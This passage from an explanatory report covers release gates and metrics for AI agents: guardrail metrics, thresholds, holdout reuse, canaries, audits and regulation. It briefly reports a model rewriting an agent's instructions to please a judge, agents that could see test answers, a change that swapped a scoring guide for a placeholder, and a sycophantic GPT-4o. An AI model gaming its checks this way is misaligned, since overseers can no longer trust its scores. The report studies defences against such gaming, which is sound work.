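A similar rule for escalation would be to choose the system that misses the fewest escalations while sending staff no more than a set number of cases. That is system B if the limit is 650 escalations per 10,000 cases, and system A if the limit is 600.

### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

A single metric can also be the wrong one. Kohavi and colleagues use the term "overall evaluation criterion" for the measure that decides whether an idea goes ahead. According to the later book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), an organisation should be able to measure it during a short experiment and believe it causally affects long-term objectives.

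Two of the main long-term goals at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, were its share of all searches and its revenue per search. When a bug in one experiment gave users very poor results, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were now useful by comparison. If Bing had judged experiments by these two measures, it would have had a reason to make its results worse.

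Kohavi and colleagues found the fault by splitting the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose a user normally has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, and after the bug has 9 sessions with 2.5 queries each (invented figures). The total rises from 20 queries to 22.5, although the user comes back less often. Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion because satisfied users return. Queries per session is harder to interpret, because a fall may mean that people found their answer sooner or that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues would therefore minimise it only among people who complete their task. Users per month can't be part of the criterion, because the experimenters decide how many people see each version.

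A benefits office could make the same mistake if it judged its agent by the number of cases it closes each month. People who get a wrong decision often apply again, which gives the agent more cases to close.

Kohavi and colleagues still want revenue to rise, but not at the expense of measures such as sessions per user. Measures used this way are called guardrail metrics. They need not improve, but they must not fall below a stated limit. Bing (2013) describes an experiment that added links to advertisements, aiming to raise average revenue per user without degrading key measures of user engagement. Revenue rose but engagement fell, so the links did not meet the criterion in that test, though they would have passed a gate based on revenue alone. Bing valued the difference between the two layouts at tens of millions of dollars.

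### Four gates for three systems

An organisation can combine measures in several ways, and its choice affects which of systems A, B and C it releases. Suppose again that 20 of the cases are critical, and that A misses 4 of them, B misses 2 and C misses 6.

| Gate | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation F1 of at least 0.80 | 0.80, pass | 0.80, pass | 0.80, pass |
| 0.6 × recall + 0.4 × precision of at least 0.80 | 0.80, pass | 0.83, pass | 0.79, fail |
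| Expected cost of at most 2,000 | 2,500, fail | 1,625, pass | 3,375, fail |
| Recall of at least 0.85, at most 2 critical misses and at most 650 escalations | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The F1 gate releases all three. It rests on the value judgement that catching one more case is worth about 2.5 more escalations, and it gives critical cases the same weight as any others.

The second gate uses a weighted composite, and choosing the weights is a value judgement. With equal weights, all three systems pass and C comes first with 0.817, but B overtakes C when recall's weight is above about 52%. Few committees could explain why they chose 50% rather than 55%, yet that choice determines whether the best-scoring system misses 150 people or 50.

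Composite benchmarks, which combine results from many tasks into one ranking, have a similar weakness. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Zhang and Hardt found that the more the tasks disagreed about which models are best, the more easily irrelevant changes altered the overall ranking. This is a problem because a second measure is useful only if it sometimes disagrees with the first. For example, if recall and precision always put systems in the same order, adding recall to precision wouldn't change the ranking, however the two were weighted.

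A composite also lets a good result on one measure make up for a bad result on another. With equal weights, a system that misses 200 of the 500 people but never escalates needlessly scores 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.80 and passes. F1 penalises the imbalance more and gives that system 0.75. For a cat-photo app that occasionally lets through pornographic images, Ng advises changing the metric to penalise those images heavily. This helps, but a large enough gain in accuracy could still outweigh the penalty.

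The third gate adds up expected losses, giving a review a weight of 1 and a missed case a weight of 20. This value judgement is at least explicit, since anyone can ask whether a lost benefit is really as bad as 20 reviews. The organisation doesn't need the exact weight of a missed case to choose between the three systems, because B has the lowest expected loss at any weight above 2.5. It does need a weight to decide whether B is good enough to release. The limit of 2,000 is arbitrary, and all three systems would pass a gate that only required an improvement on having staff review every case.

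The fourth gate is non-compensatory, which means a good result on one measure can't make up for a failure on another. Choosing its limits requires value judgements, and the limits can produce odd results for systems close to them. A system that catches 475 cases with 660 escalations and misses one critical case has an expected cost of only 1,160, but it fails because it exceeds the limit of 650 escalations by ten. If staff could handle only 600 escalations, none of the three systems would pass. That might be the right decision, but managers under pressure to launch may prefer to raise the limit.

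### Limits first, then value

The cost-based gate and the gate with limits have complementary strengths. Prices are suitable for mistakes that an organisation can reasonably trade against each other, such as a needless review and a short delay. Limits are better for harms that nobody should be able to offset with savings elsewhere. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a framework that uses both. It calculates the net value of a deployed system:

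net value = value of correct work − λ × (running costs + retries + human review + expected cost of failures)

Here λ converts costs into the same units as value. The expected cost of failures is the probability of each kind of failure times the damage it does, summed over the kinds that have a defensible price. Severe harms are left out of this sum, and each has a maximum allowed probability instead. The framework compares net value only among systems that stay within all these limits.

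Abbas and colleagues subtract costs from value because dividing value by cost would favour systems that do very little at low cost. In their example, one system completes 20% of requests correctly at a cost of 1 cent per request, and another completes 90% at 10 cents. If each correct completion is worth a dollar, the ratios are 20 and 9, so the first system ranks higher. The net values are 19 cents and 80 cents per request, so an operator would sensibly choose the second.

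Abbas and colleagues argue that an operator shouldn't set the penalties and limits alone, because it benefits from low penalties for failures and generous limits, which make a system look more acceptable. They also want the limits to hold for every affected group as well as on average. System B, for instance, has a recall of 0.90 across 500 cases. If 50 of those cases come from people who write in a minority language and B misses 25 of them, its recall for that group is only 0.50.

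The paper's minimum reporting set has eight parts: how useful the work is, whether the system recognises which cases to escalate, how severe its failures are, what it costs to run, how much human work it needs, what changes after updates, how it handles stored memories, and how good its evidence is. An escalation F1 would cover some of the second part and little else. The paper is a conceptual proposal with no experiment, so it can't show that organisations using the framework make better decisions.

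### Gates that organisations have built

A recent case study shows how a gate with several conditions works in practice. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes the gate for a marketing assistant that one company was testing internally. Each new version had to meet five thresholds:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Tests completed successfully | At least 80% |
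| Research tests in which the assistant keeps track of the conversation | At least 90% |
| Time within which 95% of responses arrive | Under 15 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% |
| Answers that cite evidence, where the test requires it | At least 80% |

The gate promotes a version that meets all five thresholds, rolls back a version if any measure is below 70% of its threshold, and holds the rest for engineers to examine. In 38 runs, it promoted 36 times and rolled back twice. Both rejected versions had completed every test successfully but cited evidence in only half of the answers that needed it. A gate based on task success and speed alone would have promoted both.

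This is a good example of a failure that a headline metric would have hidden, but it is weaker evidence for having five measures. Evidence coverage caused both rejections and the other four measures blocked nothing, so a gate with evidence coverage alone would have made the same decisions over these 38 runs. Both failures came in the first two runs. In the comparison of gates, "severe failure" means a failure by the full gate's own rules, and nobody independently checked how much harm the two builds would have done. The 70% rule is also questionable for safety, because a version that failed a third of its safety tests would be held for examination rather than rejected outright.

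Maiorano originally had a sixth measure, for helpfulness, but merged it with task success because the two matched perfectly in all 38 runs. A duplicate measure makes a gate look more thorough without catching any more failures.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that an Italian consulting firm uses to assess systems that answer questions using a client's documents. Each measure has one of three modes. In observe mode a failure only appears in the report, in review mode it sends the case to a consultant, and in block mode it stops the release. Some failures, such as leaking personal data, always block, even if the measure is set to observe. Missing evidence never counts as a pass. If a test case has no results, the gate marks it as "not evaluable", and the version can't be promoted automatically.

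Many of AGO's scores come from language models acting as judges, so a judge's scores may block a release only after the firm has compared them with human labels from the same field. Findings by Zeloni and colleagues support this rule. On a public benchmark, a cheap judge (GPT-4.1 nano) wrote plausible explanations and made no formatting errors, yet was barely better than chance at recognising answers that the documents didn't support (AUC 0.60). GPT-4o reached 0.78 overall, but ranged from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on questions written by experts.

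AGO also compares each new version with the old one and estimates the probability that its pass rate has dropped by more than 3 percentage points. If that probability is high enough, AGO sends the new version to review or blocks it. Zeloni and colleagues simulated this with 20 to 200 test cases. When the true pass rate had fallen by 5 points, a simple comparison of the two observed rates released the worse version 29% to 42% of the time. AGO's stricter settings released it 22% to 35% of the time, but they also sent 24% to 49% of versions to review or blocked them when nothing had changed. With so few test cases, a more careful calculation mostly trades one kind of error for the other.

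Microsoft's guidance for Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, similarly recommends judging readiness by the risks and context of use rather than by a single universal score. In its example, a medium-risk customer-support agent is blocked from release if it passes fewer than 95% of tests on safety and personal data or fewer than 80% of tests on factual accuracy. A result below 85% on escalation also blocks release, and the target is 90% to 95%. Microsoft presents these figures as starting points and suggests higher ones where mistakes are more serious or no person is available to step in.

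A separate threshold for escalation is clearly better than averaging escalation with other measures, but its value depends heavily on the test cases. Microsoft's thresholds are pass rates. If an agent passes a case whenever it correctly decides whether to escalate it, the pass rate equals accuracy. On the running example's 10,000 cases, an agent that never escalates would then score 95% and pass comfortably. On a test set in which half the cases need a person, it would score 50% and fail.

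### What another measure costs

Every condition in a non-compensatory gate is another chance to reject a sound system. Suppose a sound system passes each of eight independent checks 95% of the time. It passes all eight with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so the gate rejects about a third of sound systems. For the gate to pass 95% of sound systems, each check would have to pass 99.4% of them. If the checks tend to fail together, the gate's pass rate for sound systems is between 66% and 95%.

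The problem grows when one failed case is enough to block a release, as it is for AGO's critical failures. If a check wrongly reports a failure in one case out of 1,000, a 500-case test would block a good system 39% of the time.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty in trials with co-primary endpoints, where a drug must show a benefit on each of two or more outcomes. Trials of Alzheimer's drugs have often had to show that a drug helps both patients' thinking and their ability to cope with daily life. A drug that does nothing for one of these outcomes could pass only with a lucky result on it, so researchers don't have to apply a stricter standard to each outcome. But an effective drug is more likely to fail when it must pass on both. If a trial would detect each benefit 90% of the time, and the results are independent, it would detect both only 81% of the time.

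Software companies can apply the same reasoning to guardrail metrics. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) sets out the theory behind Spotify's decision rules. It shows that guardrails don't require a stricter significance level if the company tests them for non-inferiority, but that the company must correct for the greater risk of rejecting a good change, which usually means running a larger experiment.

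A non-inferiority test passes a new version only if the data make it unlikely that the version is worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. A deterioration test passes the new version unless the data show that it is worse. The two can sound alike, but they treat a lack of data in opposite ways. Suppose the old agent has a recall of 0.90 and the margin is 0.03. If the organisation tests each version on its own sample and accepts a 5% risk of error in each test, the approximate chances of passing are

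| Cases that need a person, per version | Deterioration test, true recall 0.85 | Deterioration test, true recall 0.90 | Non-inferiority test, true recall 0.85 | Non-inferiority test, true recall 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% | 95% | 2% | 17% |
| 500 | 23% | 95% | Under 1% | 47% |
| 2,000 | Under 1% | 95% | Under 1% | 94% |

With 100 cases, the deterioration test usually passes a version that misses 50% more people than the old one. The non-inferiority test almost never passes such a version, but it also rejects most versions that are just as good as the old one. Teams therefore have a reason to collect more cases under a non-inferiority test and fewer under a deterioration test. Testing both versions on the same cases would usually help, because differences between the samples would no longer add noise to the comparison.

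A gate can also apply its limits to confidence bounds instead of measured values. With 500 cases that need a person, system B's measured recall of 0.90 has a lower 95% bound of about 0.88, so B meets a limit of 0.85 even allowing for luck. The limit on critical misses is much harder to check. B missed 2 of 20 critical cases, which is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 28%. Even a system that missed none of the 20 could have a true miss rate of up to 14%. To show with 95% confidence that an agent misses fewer than 1% of critical cases, the organisation would need to test it on about 300 of them without a miss. At the rate in the running example, finding 300 critical cases would take about 150,000 ordinary cases, so the organisation would probably have to collect or write critical cases specially.

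Poorly placed thresholds can make matters worse. In *WORKFLOWPERTURB*, Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied gates for workflows, the lists of steps that AI agents write for jobs such as dealing with a computer failure. They used language models to remove, merge or reword some of the steps in 4,973 reference workflows, producing 44,757 variants, and counted how many variants each gate would flag.

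The gate for missing steps let through 41.6% of the workflows that had lost 30% of their steps, because its threshold was close to those workflows' average score. It also flagged 21.5% of workflows in which half the steps were reworded without changing their meaning. A second gate, based on the order of the steps, flagged 21.0% of workflows with only mild merging, though it was supposed to pass them.

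A third gate compared wording and flagged 91.8% of the heavily reworded workflows, although their meaning hadn't changed. If a single failure were enough to block a release, this gate would reject those workflows however well they did on everything else. Kanda and colleagues suggest raising an alarm only when two measures fail together. This reduces false alarms but misses damage that only one measure can detect.

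An organisation can avoid much of this problem by measuring many things but letting only a few of them block a release. For the benefits agent, those might be recall, critical misses and the number of cases staff must review, each with enough test cases to support its limit. Other measures could appear in the report, as they do in AGO's observe mode. People may ignore them, as when OpenAI gave good test results more weight than its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, so someone should have to explain in writing why a bad result on one of these measures doesn't matter.

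### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) doesn't set a minimum score for high-risk systems or fix how many metrics a provider must use. Article 9 requires providers to test such systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Under Article 15, a system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and its instructions for use must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. The technical documentation must also explain why the performance metrics are appropriate for the system.

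The high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. In insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so an agent that handles claims for damaged cars would not necessarily fall under it. A provider of a benefits agent could set its threshold in advance at an escalation F1 of 0.80. But the provider would have to explain why that metric suits a system whose missed escalations can cause people to lose their income, which would be hard if it measured nothing else.

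These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as benefit decisions, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

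## How do teams keep a metric informative after it becomes a target?

Even a carefully chosen set of measures becomes a target once a release depends on it. Teams can slow the damage and notice it sooner, but each safeguard addresses only some failures, and the evidence is much better for some safeguards than for others.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Listing failures before choosing metrics | Omissions | Mostly recommendation |
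| Scoring trivial policies | Scores that reward useless behaviour | Found a real fault in one project |
| Limiting what a test reveals | Overfitting to a reused test | Proofs and simulations |
| Hidden tests and unpassable cases | Leaked answers | Field report with no comparison group |
| Secrecy, randomisation, diversification | Deliberate gaming | Recommendation |
| Staged rollout and a veto | Failures that nobody measured | Recommendation and anecdote |
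| Random audits of kept cases | Missed escalations that nobody sees | Sampling theory |
| Dates and triggers for retiring a metric | Gradual deterioration | Recommendation |

### Before anyone sees a score

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) recommends "pre-gaming" a metric. Its designers imagine how somebody could raise the score without serving the goal, then change the metric or attach conditions to it. This is a kind of pre-mortem, in which a team assumes its project has failed and works out why. For the benefits agent, the team could list failures such as a wrong payment or an unreadable hand-over, and check whether each one would change any of its metrics. If a failure would change none of them, the team needs another measure or has to knowingly accept that its metrics miss that failure.

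The exercise finds only failures that somebody can imagine, and Manheim warns that teams often carry it out badly. The remedy can also go too far. Teachers may spend less time planning lessons if a school measures their hours in class, but a rule for every useful activity would stop them from choosing what suits their pupils.

A quicker check is to score policies that do no useful work. At a prevalence of 5%, the F1 gate easily rejects an agent that escalates everything or nothing. But it passes an agent that makes the same escalation decisions as system A and then does nothing with the 9,500 cases it keeps. That agent's escalation F1 is 0.80, yet people with ordinary claims would never get a decision. Any gate that passes this agent needs another measure.

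An empty script outscored EPAM's migration agent, which shows that testing a metric with trivial policies can find faults in real projects. But a metric may give every trivial policy a low score and still reward a subtler failure, so passing these tests doesn't show that the metric is good.

The organisation should also fix the threshold, the test cases and the rules for relabelling before it sees the first score. Suppose an agent correctly escalates 399 cases, misses 101 and needlessly escalates 100. Its F1 is 0.799. If someone rechecks the misses and decides that two did not need escalation, F1 rises to 0.8004 and the agent passes. Both corrections may be right, but nobody would have looked for them if the agent had scored 0.81. A fair rule would send either a random sample of all the labels for review or no labels at all.

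### Limiting what a test reveals

A held-out test gradually loses its value, because every score tells the team something about the hidden cases. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose publishing a new score only if it clearly beats the team's previous best. They use a loss, such as the share of wrong decisions, so lower is better:

1. The organiser chooses a step, say 0.01.
2. The organiser publishes the first system's loss, rounded to the nearest 0.01.
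3. For each later system, the organiser calculates the loss privately.
4. If the loss is more than 0.01 below the last published figure, the organiser rounds and publishes it.
5. Otherwise the organiser publishes the old figure again.

Five submissions might produce these figures:

| Submission | Loss on the hidden cases | Published loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.052 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.05 |
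| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.04 |

The team never learns that its third system did slightly better than its second, so it can't build on a difference that may be due to chance. A loss between 0 and 1 can fall by 0.01 at most 100 times, which limits how much the team can learn no matter how often it submits.

Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder bounds the gap between the published loss and the true loss of the best system so far. The bound grows roughly with the cube root of log k, where k is the number of submissions. If the organiser publishes exact scores instead, a determined team can make the gap grow with √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore raises the Ladder's bound by about a quarter, but can make the gap under exact scores ten times as large.

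In a simulation, Blum and Hardt attacked a leaderboard as in the earlier example, by submitting random answers and combining the high-scoring ones by majority vote. When the leaderboard reported exact scores on 4,000 hidden labels, those scores soon became badly biased, while the Ladder's bias stayed small. Of the 500 random submissions in that example, only about seven would set a new record on average, even without a minimum step, so an attacker facing the Ladder has very little to combine.

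They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that is already accurate, but not that it prevents overfitting in practice.

Blum and Hardt's guarantee covers a loss averaged over cases, but F1 is not such an average. An organisation could instead use an average loss that counts 1 for a review and 20 for a missed escalation. Even then, the guarantee would be weak, because its margin of error for 10,000 cases is on the order of 1/∛10,000, or about 0.05, while system A's error rate is only 0.02. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) says that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one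 participant holds. Several contractors who share their results would also increase the number needed.

A deployment gate can reveal even less than the Ladder by answering only "pass" or "fail". *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) analyses a method of this kind that works for any yes-or-no question, including whether F1 is at least 0.80. The paper proves that the chance of a false pass is at most the chance for an agent chosen in advance, multiplied by the number of answer sequences the team could have received.

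If testing stops at the first pass, a team that is still trying has been told only "fail", so it can have received only one sequence of answers. On system A's test, an agent with a true F1 of 0.75 passes by luck roughly 0.03% of the time, so 100 such attempts give at most about a 3% chance of a false pass. If the organisation reported every score to two decimal places, three attempts could produce over a million different sequences, and the bound would be useless. The 3% limit also requires that the team has no other information about the hidden cases, such as which ones the agent got wrong.

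### The reusable holdout

Developers often need more than "fail" to improve a system. Dwork and colleagues propose a second method, Thresholdout, which gives a number but protects the hidden cases with random noise. It needs a training set, a hidden set, a tolerance and a budget:

1. The team asks for the average of some quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The software calculates that average on both sets.
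3. If the two differ by less than the tolerance plus a little noise, the software returns the training figure.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden figure with noise added and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.04. If a classifier scores 0.95 on the training set and 0.94 on the hidden set, the team gets back 0.95. If it scores 0.98 and 0.90, the team gets back a noisy answer near 0.90 and uses up part of its budget. As long as the team doesn't overfit, it learns almost nothing about the hidden set except that its training scores are about right. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that reveal very little about any single record.

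Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data where no classifier could beat chance. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 hidden cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the best 500 into a classifier. The classifier scored above 63% on an ordinary hidden set, although its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout's estimate was accurate to within its tolerance. In a second experiment, 20 attributes did predict the label, and the analyst could still build a good classifier using Thresholdout.

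These experiments used less noise than the proof requires, so they support the method but don't confirm its formal guarantee. A tolerance of 0.04 would also be too coarse for a deployment decision that depends on the difference between 0.78 and 0.80.

Neither method helps with faults that the hidden cases share with the training cases. If both sets have the same wrong labels, or both omit waiting times, the organisation will get an estimate of the wrong quantity, however well it protects the hidden cases.

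### Hidden, fresh and unpassable cases

Wahi hides some cases from the language models that rewrite an agent's instructions. One program splits the cases once, shows the models only the training part, and records only the overall pass rate on the rest. On the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 on 19 hidden ones. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement was real, but the rise on the hidden cases amounts to only two cases. The smaller tests had four to eight hidden cases, too few to reveal anything but gross failures.

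Wahi also plants "canary" cases that no honest agent can pass. The idea came from a test case that mistakenly required agents to report a full stop as a serious contract violation. When some agents passed it, the team discovered that those agents had access to the answers.

When there are only two possible answers, a system can match a canary's false label by chance. Suppose an organisation adds ten simple claims and deliberately labels them as needing a person. System A needlessly escalates about 1% of such cases, so it might match one of the false labels, but it has only about a 0.5% chance of matching two or more. Two matches would be a good reason to look for a leak. The organisation must leave the canaries out of the reported F1. Canaries also can't reveal cheating that doesn't use the labels.

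Fresh cases limit the damage from a leak but make scores harder to compare. Suppose an agent scored 0.83 on last year's test and 0.78 on this year's. The new cases may be harder, or the team may have overfitted to the old ones. Running a fixed rule-based system that nobody tuned on either test can help distinguish the two. If its score also falls by about 0.05, the new cases are probably harder, but if its score stays the same, the agent's 0.83 was probably inflated.

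### Secrecy, randomisation and diversification

People can't easily game a metric they don't know about. Manheim thinks secrecy works best when people understand the goal and the organisation replaces the metric after one use, as schools do with exam questions. Secrecy tends to become less effective as people work out what earns a reward. It also conflicts with fairness and transparency, which public authorities in particular owe to the people they assess. A reasonable compromise is to publish the metric and threshold but hide the test cases.

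Choosing measures at random keeps teams uncertain about which ones will count, even when they know the rules. Suppose an organisation has ten measures and draws three at random for each release. A team that neglects one measure will be caught only 30% of the time, but it can't know in advance which one is safe to neglect. However, two equally good agents may get different decisions. A measure of critical misses would also be left out of 70% of release decisions, so the organisation should always include that one and draw only the others at random.

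Another option in Manheim's list is to choose the metric after the work is finished. This makes the metric hard to game, but lets whoever chooses it favour a particular result. Manheim suggests limiting the choice to parts of a metric announced beforehand, and having somebody with no stake in the outcome make it.

Diversification means measuring more parts of the goal. Even a rough measure of one part can help, because it gives the team a reason not to neglect that part entirely. In Manheim's example, time spent in art classes is a poor measure of what pupils learn, but recording it makes schools less likely to abolish the classes. Diversification fails when one trick raises every measure. If a whole test set leaks, for example, precision, recall and accuracy all improve.

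A limit can also become a target. Manheim gives the example of rules that cap airline crews' working hours. Once airlines had to record those hours, they tried to keep crews close to the cap, so crews may now work more than before. Similarly, a supplier that charges for each review might respond to a limit of 650 escalations by designing an agent that makes 649.

Manheim supports these suggestions with examples and argument, not experiments. They are plausible, but a team would need to compare a secret or random gate with a plain one to know whether it works better.

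### Keeping some signals out of training

A check is more informative if nobody has optimised the system for it. In one of Wahi's cases, a language model rewrote an agent's instructions so that its explanations contained phrases the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects. A team that looked only at the explanation score would have missed this.

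The benefits team could train its agent on reviewers' labels and keep the results of appeals as a check. Appeals are a different kind of evidence, so they may reveal errors that the reviewers and the agent share, which a second batch of labels from the same reviewers would not. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had this weakness because it counted the same kind of rating used in training.

Keeping the evidence used for checks out of training has a drawback, because evidence good enough for a check could often improve the agent too. The separation also weakens when the team uses the check to choose between versions. If the team builds twenty versions and keeps the one with the fewest successful appeals, it has made appeals a target without training on them.

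Wahi separates roles as well as data. The model that proposes a change can't apply it, and simple rules written in code can reject a change that another model has approved. In about 50 rounds, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals. At least one of these is doubtful as evidence for the rules, because Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught the change, which had replaced a scoring guide with a placeholder.

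### Staged rollouts and the power to stop

Automatic checks can examine every new version cheaply. Guo and colleagues built software that runs ten quick cases first and continues to 100 or more only if those pass, which cut the cost of testing during development by 80%. But a version that fails one case in ten will pass all ten quick cases 35% of the time. In a four-month pilot, the software flagged 23 versions as possibly worse than earlier ones. Eight of these warnings were correct, 12 were borderline and 3 were false alarms, so between 35% and 87% were justified, depending on how one counts the borderline ones.

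In a staged rollout, the organisation gives a new agent a small share of live cases and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm, but may reveal little about missed escalations. Suppose an office gives the agent 500 cases in the first month. System A would miss about 5 of them, and an agent twice as bad would miss about 10. If the office discovers one miss in five, it would find about one from System A and two from the worse agent, and that difference is too small to tell them apart.

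To measure quiet failures, it would be better to let staff decide all 500 cases while the software records what the agent would have done. The office could then count the agent's misses directly. Staff shouldn't see the agent's decisions, because they may just agree with them. The trial saves no work while it lasts, and it can't show how claimants or staff will behave once the agent is deciding cases.

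Some problems won't show up in any metric, so a named person should be able to stop a launch on qualitative evidence. After releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to let such evidence block launches. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, where a release can go ahead after a rejection, from an effective gate, where a rejection stops it. An organisation can test which one it has by asking the named person to reject a harmless trial release.

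Judgement is also biased and open to pressure. The named person may report to an executive who wants to launch, or may trust developers who sound confident. Manheim warns that subjective evaluation encourages people to flatter the evaluator, and that managers can apply metrics selectively to justify decisions they made for other reasons.

Much of this danger goes away if the person can stop an agent that passed the gate but can't release one that failed it. Even if pressure makes them approve everything, the gate still blocks the agents it would have blocked without them, provided nobody weakened it because they were relying on the veto.

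A one-sided veto can still stop good agents. Suppose 5% of the agents that pass a gate are seriously flawed, and testers have strong doubts about 60% of the flawed agents and 10% of the sound ones. For every 1,000 agents, the veto would stop 30 flawed agents and 95 sound ones. It is worthwhile only if releasing a flawed agent is more than about three times as bad as holding back a sound one. That seems likely for agents that handle benefit claims, but less so for those that handle parcel deliveries. These percentages are invented, and testers would have to record their doubts about every release, including the ones that turn out well, to replace them with real ones.

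### Auditing the cases the agent kept

Live recall looks too high because few missed escalations come to light. The remedy is to have people check a random sample of the cases the agent kept. When n random cases contain no failures, a common approximation puts the upper limit of the failure rate, with 95% confidence, at about 3/n. System A keeps 9,500 cases, of which 100 are misses. If staff audit 300 of the kept cases and find no misses, the miss rate could still be about 1%, which allows up to about 95 misses and a recall of only 0.81.

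System A would in fact have about a 4% chance of getting such a clean audit. More typical results would be

| Cases audited | Misses found | Estimated misses among 9,500 | 95% range | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 95 | 20 to 275 | 0.59 to 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 105 | 52 to 186 | 0.68 to 0.88 |
| 3,000 | 32 | 101 | 69 to 143 | 0.74 to 0.85 |

An audit of 300 cases is too small to distinguish a good agent from a poor one, but auditing 3,000 requires six times as many reviews as the 500 escalations. An office could reduce the workload by auditing 250 cases a month and combining the results over a year, though it would then take longer to notice a sudden decline.

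Auditors should receive a mix of cases the agent kept and cases it escalated, without knowing which is which, because they may otherwise be inclined to agree with the agent. Random audits also produce a fresh test each month, since no developer could have seen the sampled cases in advance.

Simple random samples are poor at finding rare failures. Auditors can find more of them with stratified sampling, in which they divide cases into groups and sample some groups more heavily. Suppose 4 of system A's 100 misses are critical. A random audit of 300 kept cases has only a 12% chance of including any of them. Now suppose that 200 of the kept cases have a warning sign, such as an eviction notice in the file, and that these include all 4 critical misses and 6 ordinary ones. If staff check all 200 and a random 100 of the other 9,300, they will find every critical miss while still checking only 300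 cases.

The results then need weighting. Staff would find 10 misses in the first group and, typically, 1 in the second. They checked only one in 93 cases in the second group, so that miss represents 93, and the estimated total is 103. Treating all 300 cases as a simple random sample would wrongly give 11/300 × 9,500, or about 350. The weighted estimate is still very uncertain, because finding two misses in the second group instead of one would raise it to 196. An office that wants to find critical misses and also measure recall needs a larger sample.

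Jarmak illustrates the same problem in checking an automated grader. If 2% of items have a defect, a random sample of 100 contains about two, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defective items in the sample, missing one changes it by 2.5 points. Stratifying works only if somebody can tell in advance which cases might be critical, so part of the sample must still be random to cover kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

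### Checking the measuring instrument

Sometimes the fault lies in the software or labels that produce the score. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) uses the title term for cases where a system is failing, its measurements look the same as a healthy system's, and no other signal reveals the problem. The blindness is incidental if the available data could reveal the failure but nobody uses them that way, and structural if no calculation on those data could reveal it.

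In the running example, waiting times are an incidental gap if the office already stores the date of each escalation and each decision, because someone only has to subtract one from the other. Missed escalations are a structural gap if the office has data only on escalated cases. A better formula won't close that gap, so the office needs new evidence, such as an audit.

One of Bajaj's examples is a fault in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models. A correction used an average over the whole sequence when it should have used a separate ratio for each token (a word or part of a word). The training curves looked normal even though the updates to the model were wrong. A contributor found the fault by comparing the code with the published specification of another model.

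Bajaj classifies 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent failures. This is weak evidence of how common such failures are, because it comes from a single independent researcher, public incidents aren't a random sample, and one of the six categories is silent by definition. It is still a good reason to test the metric as well as the system.

A team can start by testing the scoring software on inputs whose correct scores are known. A perfect set of answers should score 1, an empty one should score 0, and unreadable output should stop the test instead of receiving a default score. The software should also check that it scored every case and that it tested the version the organisation intends to release.

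Agreement between graders needs a similar check. Jarmak gives the example of two graders who agree on 90 of 100 answers. They both pass 85 and both fail 5, and each passes 5 that the other fails. Since each passes 90% of answers, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

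This is much less impressive than 90%. When two graders pass everything, kappa is undefined (0/0), which is appropriate because their complete agreement is no evidence of skill.

Repairing an automated judge can be difficult. Wahi rewrote the guidance for a judge of code quality four times, but it matched the reference scores no more often. The judge improved only when it had to give its reasons before its score, which raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. However, people had supplied the reference scores for only 15 of the 54 collections of code, and a language model adjusted to match those scores had supplied the rest. During calibration, the judge reached 80% agreement on the 15, so it seems to have overfitted to them.

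### When to retire a metric

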